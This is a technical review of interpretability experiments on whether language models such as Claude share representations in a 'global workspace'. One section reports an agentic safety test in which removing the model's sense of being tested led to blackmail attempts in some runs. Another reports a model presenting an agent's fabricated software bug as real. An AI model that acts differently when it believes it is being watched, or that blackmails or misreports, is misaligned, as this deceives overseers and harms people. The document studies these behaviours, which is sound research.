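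Thresholds that are correlated across sentences are only weak evidence of a single competition, since a sentence that suits China better than France could lower the thresholds of separate circuits too. Thresholds that vary between sentences but nearly match within each one are much less likely to occur by chance. If every threshold were always 0.50, the test couldn't distinguish one competition from three.

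A model's most likely answer always changes abruptly, because one answer has to overtake the other, so an abrupt change in the text doesn't show whether the underlying signal also changed abruptly. The experiment should instead measure the α at which the two answers' scores cross. It should also blend the countries only within the sentence and ask each question in a separate branch. Even then, as with a branched swap, the model can use the lower layers, where both countries remain mixed, when it answers a question, and resolve the mixture again at a different α.

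The readouts could also switch at the same point if the network determines the country early and then makes a separate copy for each task, since all the copies would have the same threshold. Blending the activations in a middle layer, at one position and along a few directions, would help rule this out.

### Two countries in one embedding

Gurnee and colleagues blended countries in Claude at the input. Every token starts out as a fixed vector, its embedding, and they replaced the embedding of a country's name with

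(1 − α)e_B + αe_A

in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They used sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences, which makes 640 combinations. For each one, they varied α from 0 to 1 and recorded the residual stream at the blended token in every layer.

To see which country an activation resembled, they measured its position on the line between the activations for the two unblended countries. With h(α) as the activation in a given layer, this projection share is

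share = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / |h(1) − h(0)|²

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A by construction. It doesn't use the J-lens, so a sharp switch can't be an artefact of that method. But it doesn't measure movement away from the line between B and A, so an activation with a share near 1 has moved all the way in A's direction but may still differ from A's activation in other directions.

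In the early layers, the share rose roughly in proportion to α. From about 38% of the model's depth, which is also where the workspace layers start according to other measurements, the share stayed near 0 or 1 and jumped between them at a threshold value of α. The J-lens readings changed over a similar range of layers. After the first few layers, they included a country's name when the input was nearly all one country, but neither name when it was ambiguous. By 38% of the depth, they included one of the names even for the most ambiguous blends.

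The switch sharpened gradually with depth. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much α had to change for the share to go from 10% to 90%, and this width fell steeply between about 21% and 42% of the way through the model. The part of the activation along the two countries' J-lens directions switched somewhat more sharply than the part outside the J-space, and reached its narrowest width earlier. However, the outside part eventually switched sharply too, so sharp switching is not unique to the J-space.

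All these measurements come from internal activations and J-lens readings at a single token. Gurnee and colleagues did not ask the model for the blended country's capital, language or continent, so the experiment does not show whether several behavioural readouts share a threshold. A good starting point would be to ask those three questions after each sentence, using the same 640 combinations.

### All-or-none entry in people and in Claude

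The experiment was a response to a prediction about the brain from the neuronal version of the theory, that a content enters the workspace through ignition. Ignition is a late, sudden burst of self-amplifying activity that happens either in full or not at all. In the first draft of their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache objected that nobody had shown this in Claude. They asked for a test with a stimulus of graded strength, such as an image at different levels of contrast. If ignition occurs, the J-space should switch on at a threshold, while activity in earlier layers should rise steadily. They wrote that it would be even better to present stimuli exactly at the threshold and look for two distinct outcomes across runs.

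For people, they cite Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), who tested this in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*. Twenty participants listened to vowels in noise while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. In one session they identified each vowel and rated how audible it was. Average activity rose steeply with the strength of the sound, but that alone can't establish ignition, because the average rises in the same way whether every trial responds a little more or more trials respond fully. The variation between trials can distinguish the two. If a share p of trials is in a high state and the rest are in a low state, with a gap Δ between them, the mixture adds

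p(1 − p)Δ²

to the variance. This is largest when half the trials are in each state, so variability should peak at the threshold.

Sergent and colleagues found such a peak in brain activity from about 250 to 300 milliseconds after the sound. Before that, the variation in activity either stayed constant or increased with the strength of the sound. The audibility ratings at the threshold also fell into two groups, one near 0% and one above 50%. The state of the brain on a single trial predicted whether the participant would report hearing the sound, with a score above 0.75 for most of the period from 250 to 700 milliseconds (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The internal measurement and the report therefore tended to agree on individual trials, and a blending test should look for this kind of agreement. The two-state pattern also appeared in a session where participants had no task involving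 the sounds, so the decision about what to report can't explain it.

To look for two outcomes, Gurnee and colleagues took the α for each pair of countries that was most ambiguous on average across the sentences. In early layers, most shares were near 0.5. By halfway through the model, the J-space shares had split into two groups near 0 and 1, while many of the shares outside the J-space were still in the middle. In later layers, those had split too. After seeing these data, Dehaene and Naccache added that the J-space soon settles fully on one reading of an ambiguous input. They see signs of limited capacity but consider it unclear whether the limits resemble those in humans. Gurnee and colleagues also leave open whether the competition they observed corresponds to ignition.

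This caution is justified because a blend always contains a country, so it tests which of two contents dominates, whereas ignition concerns whether a content enters at all. Fading France into a neutral embedding would test ignition more closely. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) moves towards the image test by giving vision-language models evidence for a concept in a picture, in a sentence, in both or in neither. Either kind of evidence made the concept easier to read from the models' internal states, but the evidence was either present or absent, with no levels in between, so the experiment could not locate a threshold.

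The two groups of shares are also weaker evidence than two groups of human responses. A person may hear a faint sound on one trial and miss the identical sound on the next. A model with fixed weights computes the same activations every time for the same input, as van Rooyen (2026) points out in *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, so any variation must come from the stimuli. In Claude's case, it came from the sentences. Suppose the sentences' thresholds are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7 and each transition is 0.1 wide. Then at α = 0.5, only a quarter of the sentences are mid-transition, and the rest form two groups. The split therefore adds little to the finding that individual transitions are narrow.

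Van Rooyen's simulations show that this can mislead a formal test. Van Rooyen applied the statistical models that Sergent and colleagues used, unchanged, to simulated language model data. The models wrongly indicated two states in 989 of 12,000 datasets whose responses varied smoothly. In the setting where thresholds differed most between concepts, this error occurred in 651 of 1,000 datasets. An adapted procedure produced no such errors, although its uncertainty intervals still need correcting. Van Rooyen has also designed a study of Qwen3.6-27B using texts that contain zero to eight clues about an unnamed concept. This is closer to the graded stimulus that Dehaene and Naccache requested, but the study has no confirmatory results yet and measures only internal activity.

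Experimenters could get different results from the same sentence by adding a little random noise to the blended embedding. Near the threshold, some runs would settle on France and others on China. If the answers about the capital, language and continent all matched the same country in each run, they would very likely depend on the same settled content.

### Sharp switching without broadcast

A network can also switch sharply between contents that have nothing to do with a workspace. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) blended the activations of two prompts at the last token, just after the first layer, and measured how far the final layer's activation moved. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text ending in "in" instead of "very". For most of the blend, the output stayed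 close to what one of the prompts would have produced, with a sudden jump in between. They call the parts of the blend where the output barely changed "stable regions".

The jump between "very" and "in" looks much like the one between two countries, even though choosing between these words mainly affects the grammar of the next word, a routine part of text prediction. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps became sharper with training and model size, while the change was almost linear in models with random weights. Most of this evidence comes from blends near the input. In a preliminary test after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B, a quarter of the way through the model, the jump was smoother but still clear.

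The LessWrong post *activation plateaus where and how they emerge* (2025) traced the jumps in GPT-2 Large to the MLPs. Holding the MLP outputs constant throughout the blend eliminated the flat regions, while holding the attention outputs constant changed little. An MLP works on one position at a time, so a sharp switch doesn't require information to move between positions.

The flat regions in GPT-2 Large also became more pronounced with each layer. Small changes at each layer can add up to a sharp switch. If every layer increases an activation's distance from the midpoint by 20% until it reaches one side, fifteen layers multiply that distance by 1.2¹⁵, or about 15. A transition that was 0.8 wide then shrinks to about 0.05, even though no single layer makes a sudden change.

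The gradual narrowing in Claude fits this account. The narrowing largely stops near the start of the workspace layers. This could mean that something special happens there, or the transition might just have little room left to shrink. In Claude, blending "very" and "in" would be a useful control. If that switch sharpened at the same depth, the sharpening would not be specific to contents that enter the J-space.

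The same problem affects measures that treat steepness as a sign of ignition. In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) weakened the input to models from five families and fitted an S-shaped curve to probe accuracy across layers. The average steepness was 130 for standard transformers and 69 for Mamba, which has no attention. By Rahbar's formula, these values correspond to transitions 0.03 and 0.06 layers wide, which are too narrow to tell apart with one probe reading per layer. The prediction that stronger inputs would give steeper curves also failed. Since the index measures how suddenly information becomes readable with depth, even a reliable value would not show whether several consumers switch at the same input strength.

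The closest existing comparison of behavioural readouts under graded evidence is *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), which compares a model's stated estimate of a coin's bias with the tosses it generates when it continues a record. A slope of 1 means that a readout moves one for one with the evidence. In Llama-3.1-8B, the continuation followed a record of 64 tosses with a slope of 0.74, but the slope was only 0.01 when the prompt stated the bias outright. The smaller models' estimates showed the opposite pattern, with slopes of 0.02 to 0.32 for a record of 64 tosses and mostly 0.5 to 1.0 for evidence stated outright. The same evidence can move one readout a long way and leave another almost unchanged. In larger models the two readouts came to use the same evidence, so separate thresholds in a small transformer would be weak evidence about a model the size of Claude.

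## Removing shared representations and the attention heads that carry them

Ablation only removes content from the network, whereas swaps and blends insert different content. Ablation can therefore show that a readout depends on the removed content, but not that the readout would change to match a replacement.

Gurnee and colleagues took questions with a hidden intermediate step, removed the J-lens direction for the intermediate word, and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved. The shift was about twice as large as when they removed the direction that the logit lens or the tuned lens gives for the same word. The J-lens direction therefore affects the output more, but the probabilities could have shifted just as far if removing it had made the model produce nonsense.

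With ablation, experimenters don't have to work out what each answer should become. They can therefore remove many representations at once and test tasks such as writing a sonnet, which have no single answer like "French" or "rugby".

### Removing the ten strongest directions

At every token position in each layer of a chosen band, Gurnee and colleagues removed the activation's components along its ten most active J-lens directions. They left in place the directions for any token that the intact model ranked among its ten most likely next tokens, because removing those would mainly have tested whether the model could still output its answer. Light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers, and a control removed random directions over the medium range.

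Before ablation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered nearly all of 50 questions that require an unspoken intermediate step. Heavy ablation reduced its accuracy to close to zero. On ordinary text, the ablation changed next-token predictions much less at most positions. The predictions that did change usually depended on an inference about the passage, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The ablated model still wrote fluently, but its continuations were generic and missed the inference.

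The same ablation had very different effects across a set of fourteen tasks:

| Result of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Score at or near the intact model's, even under heavy ablation | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable |
| Score well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, without ablation | Two-step questions, trivia, analogies, Caesar ciphers, translation, summaries, sonnets |
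| Much smaller loss if the model writes out its working | Maths word problems, with and without written steps |

The maths finding makes sense if the J-space holds intermediate results, because a model that writes those results down can read them back from the text and depends less on the J-space.

The other tasks split roughly into routine and flexible processing, but they also split by the form of the answer. The model picks a label, an option or a phrase from the passage in the five unaffected tasks, and has to produce its own words in the seven impaired ones. Multiple-choice questions and trivia both require factual recall, though the ablation impaired only trivia. It spared likely next tokens but not words further ahead, so it may have removed later parts of an answer that the model was preparing. Some of the loss could therefore come from damage to the model's ability to produce words.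 This can't be the whole explanation, because written working is a long answer and held up better than a bare number. Asking for the same facts in multiple-choice and open-ended form would show how much the format matters.

The word-list version of trace conditioning that Dehaene and Naccache describe avoids this problem. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word from the first when other words separated them, but not when the two were adjacent. The answer is a single word in both cases, so its form can't explain the difference. However, the gap may make the task harder, and a harder task could be more sensitive to any disturbance.

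The random-direction control is informative only if it removes as much of the activation as the real ablation does. This is difficult because the ten most active directions are selected for being large components of the activation. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked three Claude models to narrate their stream of consciousness, and removed the ten strongest directions between 38% and 54% of the way through the network. They compared this with control disturbances of the same size at every layer and position. The ablation made the models' descriptions much more mechanical, while the controls left them nearly unchanged. The ablation had a similar effect when the models described another person's feelings, and it lowered the quality of short stories only slightly. This is good evidence that the effect is specific to the J-space, although the readout here is a style of description,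 not information with a correct value.

The ablation removes whichever ten directions are strongest, so a cipher task and a sonnet task may fail because they lost different content. Even a perfect control would not rule this out. We would expect such broad damage from a unified stream, but also from the looser set of accessible representations that Butlin and colleagues describe. To test for shared content, an experimenter would have to remove one concept, such as "Spanish", and see which answers about the passage fail.

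### Removing the broadcast heads

Attention heads move information between token positions, so removing some of them cuts one of the routes by which information reaches later tokens but leaves it in place where the network computed it.

To find the heads that carry J-space contents, Gurnee and colleagues examined each head's W_OV, the matrix that converts what the head reads at one position into what it writes at another. They scored two properties:

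- Gain is the average length of W_OV·v over the J-lens directions v, compared with its length for random directions.
- Label preservation measures whether W_OV·v still resembles v more than it resembles other J-lens directions, so that "France" arrives as "France" and not as "Italy".

They ranked the heads in the workspace layers on each of the two properties, scored each head by the worse of its two ranks, and called the best 1% "broadcast heads". Most of these are in the first half of the workspace layers. They then set the broadcast heads' outputs to zero at every position. For comparison, they did the same to five random sets of heads, each the same size and from the same layers.

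| Measurement | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 J-lens tokens retained, in the most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Next-token predictions changed | 5% | 2% |
| Rate of reporting an injected concept (0.54 when intact) | 0.09 | Slightly above the intact rate |
| Loss of experiential language, compared with J-space ablation | About a third | Almost none |

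Removing these heads cut reports of injected concepts by five sixths but left 95% of next-token predictions unchanged, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. But we would also expect reports to fall if these heads served only one readout. The experimenters inject the concept into the user's message and the model names it in its reply, so attention has to carry the concept from one to the other. Heads chosen for copying J-lens directions accurately are likely to do this, whether or not they also supply information for reasoning.

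Removing the broadcast heads left about 17 of the 25 strongest J-lens tokens in place even in the most affected layers, while removing random heads left 21 or 22. Most J-space contents must therefore come from computation at the same position or from other heads. Removing the broadcast heads also affected experiential language far less than J-space ablation did. The results show that these heads form an important route for reports, but they don't yet show that several consumers depend on it.

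The branched design could provide the missing evidence. The model would read a passage that implies soccer, and separate continuations would ask for the sport, the number of players and a fixture search, with the broadcast heads removed throughout. If the heads are a shared route, all three answers should fail on the same items, but the model should still be able to name the capital of Peru. If the heads mainly serve naming, the model should fail only to name the sport. Removing the heads one at a time would also address Butlin and colleagues' concern that each head may carry only a fragment of the J-space. If removing one head affected only countries and removing another affected only numbers, the broadcast heads would be separate routes.

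The comparison with random heads could be stricter as well. The selection favours heads with high gain, so the broadcast heads probably write more strongly than the random ones. An experimenter could remove more random heads until 5% of next-token predictions change, then check whether the model still reports injected concepts. Repeating the work outside Claude would also be useful, because the Qwen replications that Nanda lists include neither the fourteen tasks nor the broadcast heads.

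### Naming a concept and avoiding it

Removing a single concept tests shared content more directly. Gurnee and colleagues did this in an experiment modelled on the inclusion/exclusion test. One of their sentences implies France without naming it, by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country the sentence describes or a country it does not describe. Both tasks depend on recognising France, but "France" is the answer to only the first.

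They kept 63 items on which the intact model did well. It had to give the implied concept with a probability of at least 85% when naming it, and at most 15% when avoiding it. They then removed the concept's J-lens direction in either the early or the late workspace layers:

| Layers, as a percentage of depth | Effect on saying "France" when asked to name it | Effect on saying "France" when asked to avoid it |
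|---|---|---|
| 38 to 54 | Almost none | About five times as likely |
| 75 to 92 | Less likely | Even less likely than before |

Late in the network, the direction seems to push the model towards saying the word, regardless of the instruction. In the early workspace layers, the model seems to use the same concept to avoid the word. Dehaene and Naccache compare this early use to the prefrontal cortex's role in suppressing a dominant response.

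The model's score on these items was near-perfect to begin with, so almost any disturbance could have increased the failures. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also suppressed a different concept from the same category by an equal amount, which had a much smaller effect. The fivefold increase in failures under the original intervention was from a low starting point, so the model may still have avoided the word on most items.

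The late ablation lowers the probability of "France" under both instructions, which makes the model worse at naming France and better at avoiding it. Counting only failed tasks would make this effect look local. Before removing content, experimenters should therefore predict how each answer will change, as they would for a swap.

The experiment also complicates the idea that a workspace makes a concept available to many processes at once. A forward pass goes through the layers in order, and the process that suppresses "France" appears to read the concept well before the process that says it. In a transformer, "at once" can at most mean that a concept stays available over a range of layers and different processes read it at different depths. An intervention on a few adjacent layers may therefore affect one process and miss another. If an experimenter swapped France for Italy only in the early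 workspace layers, the model might avoid Italy when told to avoid the country, but still name France when told to name it.

### Later layers can restore what an ablation removes

An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model never used the removed content, because later layers may compensate for the removal. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect in a 2023 study of a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family completing factual statements. They measured how much each layer's output directly added to the score of the most likely word. They then replaced that output with its value from other prompts, let the later layers recompute, and measured how far the score fell.

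For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the layer's direct contribution. It should have been at least as large, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, removing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. Some later MLP layers, which normally lower the likely word's score, also lowered it less.

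McGrath and colleagues do not determine whether layer 20 restored only the next word's score or also the information that layer 18 would have passed to other parts of the network. This difference is crucial for a test of broadcast because, if only the score is restored, the model can still name the content but loses every other use of it.

The invented numbers below show how unequal repair could make content with three equal uses look local. Each answer starts 2 points ahead of its nearest competitor, and 3 points of its score come from the content.

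| Readout | Lead before | Lost through ablation | Restored by later layers | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the sport | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Number of players | 2 | 3 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Fixture search | 2 | 3 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The model still names the sport but gets the other two answers wrong. If later layers restored more than 1 point for every readout, no answer would change, and the model would appear not to use the removed content. Recording the scores as well as the answers would reveal part of the loss in both cases.

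Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), removed individual attention heads in Pythia-1B and measured the effects over a million tokens. The model partly compensated for the removal of many heads in later layers, but a small loss usually remained. This self-repair occurred even for heads in the last layer, which have no attention or MLP layer after them. One reason is the normalisation step before the unembedding, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. If removing a head shrinks the stream by 10%, this step enlarges everything that remains by about 11%. This rescaling accounts for at most 30% of the recovery, according to *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026).

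Backup components can be hard to detect until the main ones are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined this in GPT-2 small, where three attention heads are mainly responsible for completing a sentence with the right name and eight known heads serve as backups. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed raised this to 94%. If a readout survives an ablation, the experimenter should therefore look for components that have become more important and remove those too.

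The depth of the ablation also matters, because an early removal leaves more layers to rebuild the content. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* tested this by erasing an interaction between two sets of changes merged into one model, one for code and one for safety. Erasing it at layers 3 to 8 had almost no lasting effect on the output, but erasing it at layers 20 and 25 had a clear effect in all three training runs. The J-space ablation partly guards against rebuilding by repeating the removal in every layer of its band, but the content can still return in later layers.

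*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that some of the apparent repair after an ablation comes from components that were already opposing the signal, rather than from a reaction to the damage. It cites Oskin's study of 18 models, in which contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as those in its favour. If opposition is this strong, removing a representation could remove both the support and the opposition, leaving the answer almost unchanged.

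An ablation can also fail because it removes too little. In Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda, Blank and Bhatia found that Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" often appeared in the J-lens after ambiguous sentences. Removing the directions for these tokens had very little effect, but pushing the activations away from those directions made the model less likely to recognise puns and continue rhymes. Such a push can make up for an incomplete ablation, but it may also simply disrupt the model.

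In the France experiment, naming the country depended on the "France" direction in the late workspace layers but survived its removal from the early ones. After the early ablation, the late layers must therefore have got "France" from somewhere else. To test whether later layers repaired the loss, an experimenter could measure how strongly the layers after the early band write the "France" direction with and without the ablation. If they write it more strongly with the ablation, they are compensating for the loss. If they write it equally strongly in both cases, naming has its own source for the country, and swapping "France" for "Italy" in the early layers should change which country the model avoids but not which one it names.

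## Effects on unspoken steps, later words and actions

Most of the readouts so far have been answers the model gives right after the intervention. A workspace should also supply contents for steps the model never writes down, words later in the text, and actions such as tool calls. These readouts are harder to interpret because other causes and the model's own written output also influence them.

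### Steps the model never writes down

In the earlier example, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 legs to 6. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested this kind of replacement on 50 questions that have an unspoken intermediate step, choosing each new concept at random from the same category as the original. The answer for the new concept became the most likely output in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With only 50 questions, the gap between Haiku and the other two models could be due to chance.

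Such a swap can also work across languages. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", Sonnet 4.5 answered with the Chinese word for "big", while the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". A J-lens direction can therefore do more than make the model print the token it represents.

To check whether other directions would work as well, Gurnee and colleagues built a second representation of each intermediate concept without the J-lens. They averaged activations over prompts that imply the same concept through different clues, and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They then split the result into a J-space part, with 10% to 15% of the variance, and a remainder. Across 90 questions, the swaps had these success rates:

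| What the swap exchanged | Answers that changed to fit the new concept |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The J-space part of the second representation | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held at its original values | 6% |

The remainder matters more here than it did for naming an item. Most of its effect still seems to pass through the J-space, since later layers can detect the new concept in the remainder and write it back into the J-space. Holding the J-space part fixed blocks this route, but it also keeps the old concept at its original strength in the later layers. A consumer that reads both parts might therefore still produce the old answer, so the 6% probably understates what the remainder can do alone.

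The earlier comparison of concept and answer swaps suggested that the model uses the intermediate concept first. Arithmetic shows the order more directly. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top J-lens reading in Opus 4.5 was 21 about 71% of the way through the network, 42 slightly later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that these values affect the result at the same depths. Swapping 21 after the multiplication would therefore leave the answer at 49, even though the model had used 21 to compute it.

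### A planned rhyme and a choice of letter

Sonnet 4.5 followed the line "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The J-lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead, so the swap changed both the rhyme and the word before it.

The change from "coming" to "morning" is more informative than the change in the ending, because the model had not yet written a rhyme that could have influenced it. Once the line contains "morning", "light" follows naturally and rhymes with "night", so the model might have written it even without the swap. An experimenter could test this by fixing the text up to the last word. If the patched model wrote "light" after "the coming", the swap would have a direct effect on the ending. If an unpatched model wrote "light" after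 "the morning", the word "morning" would be enough to explain the ending. The evidence so far is a single couplet, and the rhyme result was one of those that Nanda could not replicate in Qwen.

Gurnee and colleagues also used a swap to reverse a decision. The model saw a record of choices between A and B that ended in A, and the prompt said that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. It had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then reply with one letter. The J-lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version, where the model chose A, and "switch" in the sad version, where it chose B. Swapping the two strategies reversed both choices.

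Neither strategy names a letter, so the model seems to have combined the new strategy with the record. But the record ended in A in both versions, so "switch" always led to B, and a simple association between "switch" and B would give the same result. Testing records that end in B would settle this, because "switch" should then produce A if the model uses the record. Asking the model whether the outcome had made it happy or sad would also help. That answer should stay the same, since the swap replaces the strategy but not the outcome behind it.

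### An action with several causes

Gurnee and colleagues also ran Sonnet 4.5 as an agent in a safety test that gave it an opportunity to take a harmful action, in this case blackmail. The model often wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. Removing the concept of being tested from its activations had very different effects on what it wrote and what it did:

| Readout | Intact model | Concept removed |
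|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the reasoning mentions a test | 71% | 3% |
| Runs in which the model attempts the harmful action | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The increase in harmful actions is small but unlikely to be due to chance. If the removal had no effect and the runs were independent, the probability that all 13 harmful actions would occur in the half of the runs with the removal would be less than 1 in 8,000.

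In the large majority of runs, the model still refused and gave ethical reasons. If either recognising a test or objecting to the action is enough to make the model refuse, removing the recognition can change the action only when the objection is missing. The concept of a test could therefore contribute to the decision in every run, and the action would still rarely change. An unchanged action is weak evidence against broadcast unless the action depends mainly on the content that the experimenter removed.

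The drop in written mentions may also exaggerate the effect on the model's recognition of the test, because the removal could stop the model from writing "test" even if it still recognised one. The 13 harmful actions are better evidence that the removal changed more than the model's vocabulary.

Removing concepts changed behaviour much more in an experiment where those concepts were the main cause of the behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when asked, then tested it without asking for any. In one test, the model had to report on work in which an agent had fabricated a software bug. Training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, where 0 means openly admitting the fabrication and 1 means presenting the bug as real. Removing ethics-related J-lens directions raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at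 0.25.

Before editing a model's internal states, an experimenter can check how much an action depends on particular content by changing that content in the prompt. If the model refuses just as often when the prompt makes the situation look real, there is little reason to expect an internal edit to change the action.

### Direct effects and effects through the text

In the agent experiment, the model wrote its reasoning before it acted. The edit may have influenced the action directly, or only by changing the reasoning that the model then read back. Holding the reasoning text fixed distinguishes between these two possibilities.

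Suppose the model writes some reasoning before a tool call, and a patch replaces soccer with rugby. Let Y(p, t) be the score of the rugby call minus the score of the soccer call. Here p is 1 with the patch and 0 without it, while t is the reasoning, either t₀ from the unpatched run or t₁ from the patched run. The total effect is then

Y(1, t₁) − Y(0, t₀) = [Y(1, t₀) − Y(0, t₀)] + [Y(1, t₁) − Y(1, t₀)]

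The first bracket is the direct effect, and the second is the effect of the changed text with the patch in place. With invented scores, the four combinations might look like this:

| | Reasoning about soccer (t₀) | Reasoning about rugby (t₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the patch | −4 | 2 |
| With the patch | −1 | 5 |

The patch directly raises the score by 3 points, and the text adds another 6. With the soccer reasoning held fixed, though, the score rises only to −1, so the model still makes the soccer call. Counting only changed calls would therefore miss the direct effect.

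The direct effect is easiest to isolate when the tool call is the first thing the model writes, because no earlier text of its own could have influenced the call. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, used pairs of coding requests that differ in one verb. For example, Qwen3-8B called a tool when asked to "write" a function but replied in ordinary text when asked to "discuss" one. They copied the layer 24 activation at the last prompt position from the run that called a tool into the run that didn't. In every held-out pair, the model then began its response with the marker that opens a tool call.

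The average difference between the two kinds of run also controlled calls for web searches, database queries and emails. These calls all begin with the same marker, so they amount to a single readout, and the result shows broad control over one decision. The effect was weaker in long agent conversations, where subtracting the difference suppressed 36.7% of calls and adding it produced calls on 70% of turns that would otherwise have been text.

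A tool call's name and arguments can change together for a trivial reason. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, steered eight models from one tool to another by adding the average difference between the two tools' activations at the last prompt token. The named tool switched in 56% to 78% of tool pairs, and the arguments often adapted too. For instance, when a question about the weather in Tokyo went to the search tool, the model searched for "weather in Tokyo".

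However, Wu and colleagues made this edit in the last layer, where it can only affect the first token the model writes. Any change in the arguments must therefore come from the tool name the model has already written. When steered from "get_weather" towards "get_news", which starts with the same token, the models wrote "get" and then completed it as "get_weather". When Wu and colleagues instead typed the new tool's name into the prompt, without steering, Gemma 3 4B produced arguments in the right format in 70% of cases, the same as with steering. Qwen 3 4B did so in 27% of cases, compared with 23% with steering.

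An edit in the middle layers could affect a tool call's arguments directly, and not only by changing the tool name, because later tokens can attend to the edited activations. To test this, an experimenter could insert the same tool name in a patched and an unpatched run, then compare the arguments.

Separating the routes is harder in models that reason at length before acting. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that before two such models had written any reasoning, a probe could predict whether they would call a tool. At the highest strength, adding or subtracting a tool-call direction changed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the aim was to produce or prevent a call.

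The written reasoning often justified the new decision. In one example, Qwen3-4B was asked to play a song when its only tool was a volume control. Without steering, it explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. Two AI judges agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering had made this model call a tool on one benchmark. In 53 of them, they judged that the reasoning relied on invented facts, values or intentions.

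In that setting, steering produced calls in 62% of cases when the model reasoned first and in 29% when it didn't. This suggests the written reasoning amplifies the effect. But Esakkiraja and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote, so longer reasoning also gave the intervention more tokens to act on. Copying the steered reasoning into an unsteered run would show how much of the effect the text can produce by itself.

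Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, edited text and activations separately. Their agent, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, had to navigate a grid. They interrupted its reasoning and made it choose a direction immediately. When they replaced the reasoning with text from a different decision, the model gave that decision's action an average probability of 60% to 67%, and the original decision's action 13% to 17%. Even one sentence in favour of the second-choice action often changed the decision.

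Editing the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens had much less effect. Adding a direction associated with an action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. Replacing the whole state of these tokens with a donor's produced the donor's action in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

This comparison favours the text because the transplant replaced all the reasoning up to that point, whereas the activation edits left earlier reasoning in place, where it could still support the old action. Okcu and colleagues also chose the site because a probe there could read how settled the model's choice was, rather than which action it had chosen. Their other measurements suggest that the edits may have come too late. The preferred action typically settled about halfway through the reasoning, and explicit statements of a decision, where they occurred, came a median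 of 523 tokens later. A joint test should therefore apply its patch before the reasoning begins.

### One patch and four readouts

No published study appears to have measured the effects of a single patch on the next token, later reasoning, a probe's output and a tool call together. Esakkiraja and colleagues come closest, but they steered the model throughout its response. All their readouts also concern whether to call a tool, so they don't show whether the same content can supply different answers.

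A small experiment could fill this gap using an open-weight model and about 100 passages that imply a sport without naming it. The experimenter would patch soccer to rugby within each passage, save the cache, and continue from separate copies:

| Readout | Continuation | Soccer | Rugby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | Name the sport | soccer | rugby |
| Later reasoning | A match starts at 3:00 with a 15-minute break and no added time; when does it end? | 4:45 | 4:35 |
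| Probe | Read the sport at the end of each question | soccer | rugby |
| Tool call | Book a pitch for two full teams, using a tool that accepts only the number of people | 22 | 30 |

The end time and the booking need different facts about the sport, and the tool has no field for its name. But the model could write "rugby" in its reasoning and work out the rest from that word. The experimenter should run these two continuations both with free reasoning and with a fixed sentence such as "I need to work this out from the passage." The sentence shouldn't name either sport, because an explicit mention of soccer could override the patch. As a further check, the experimenter would copy the patched model's free reasoning into an unpatched run.

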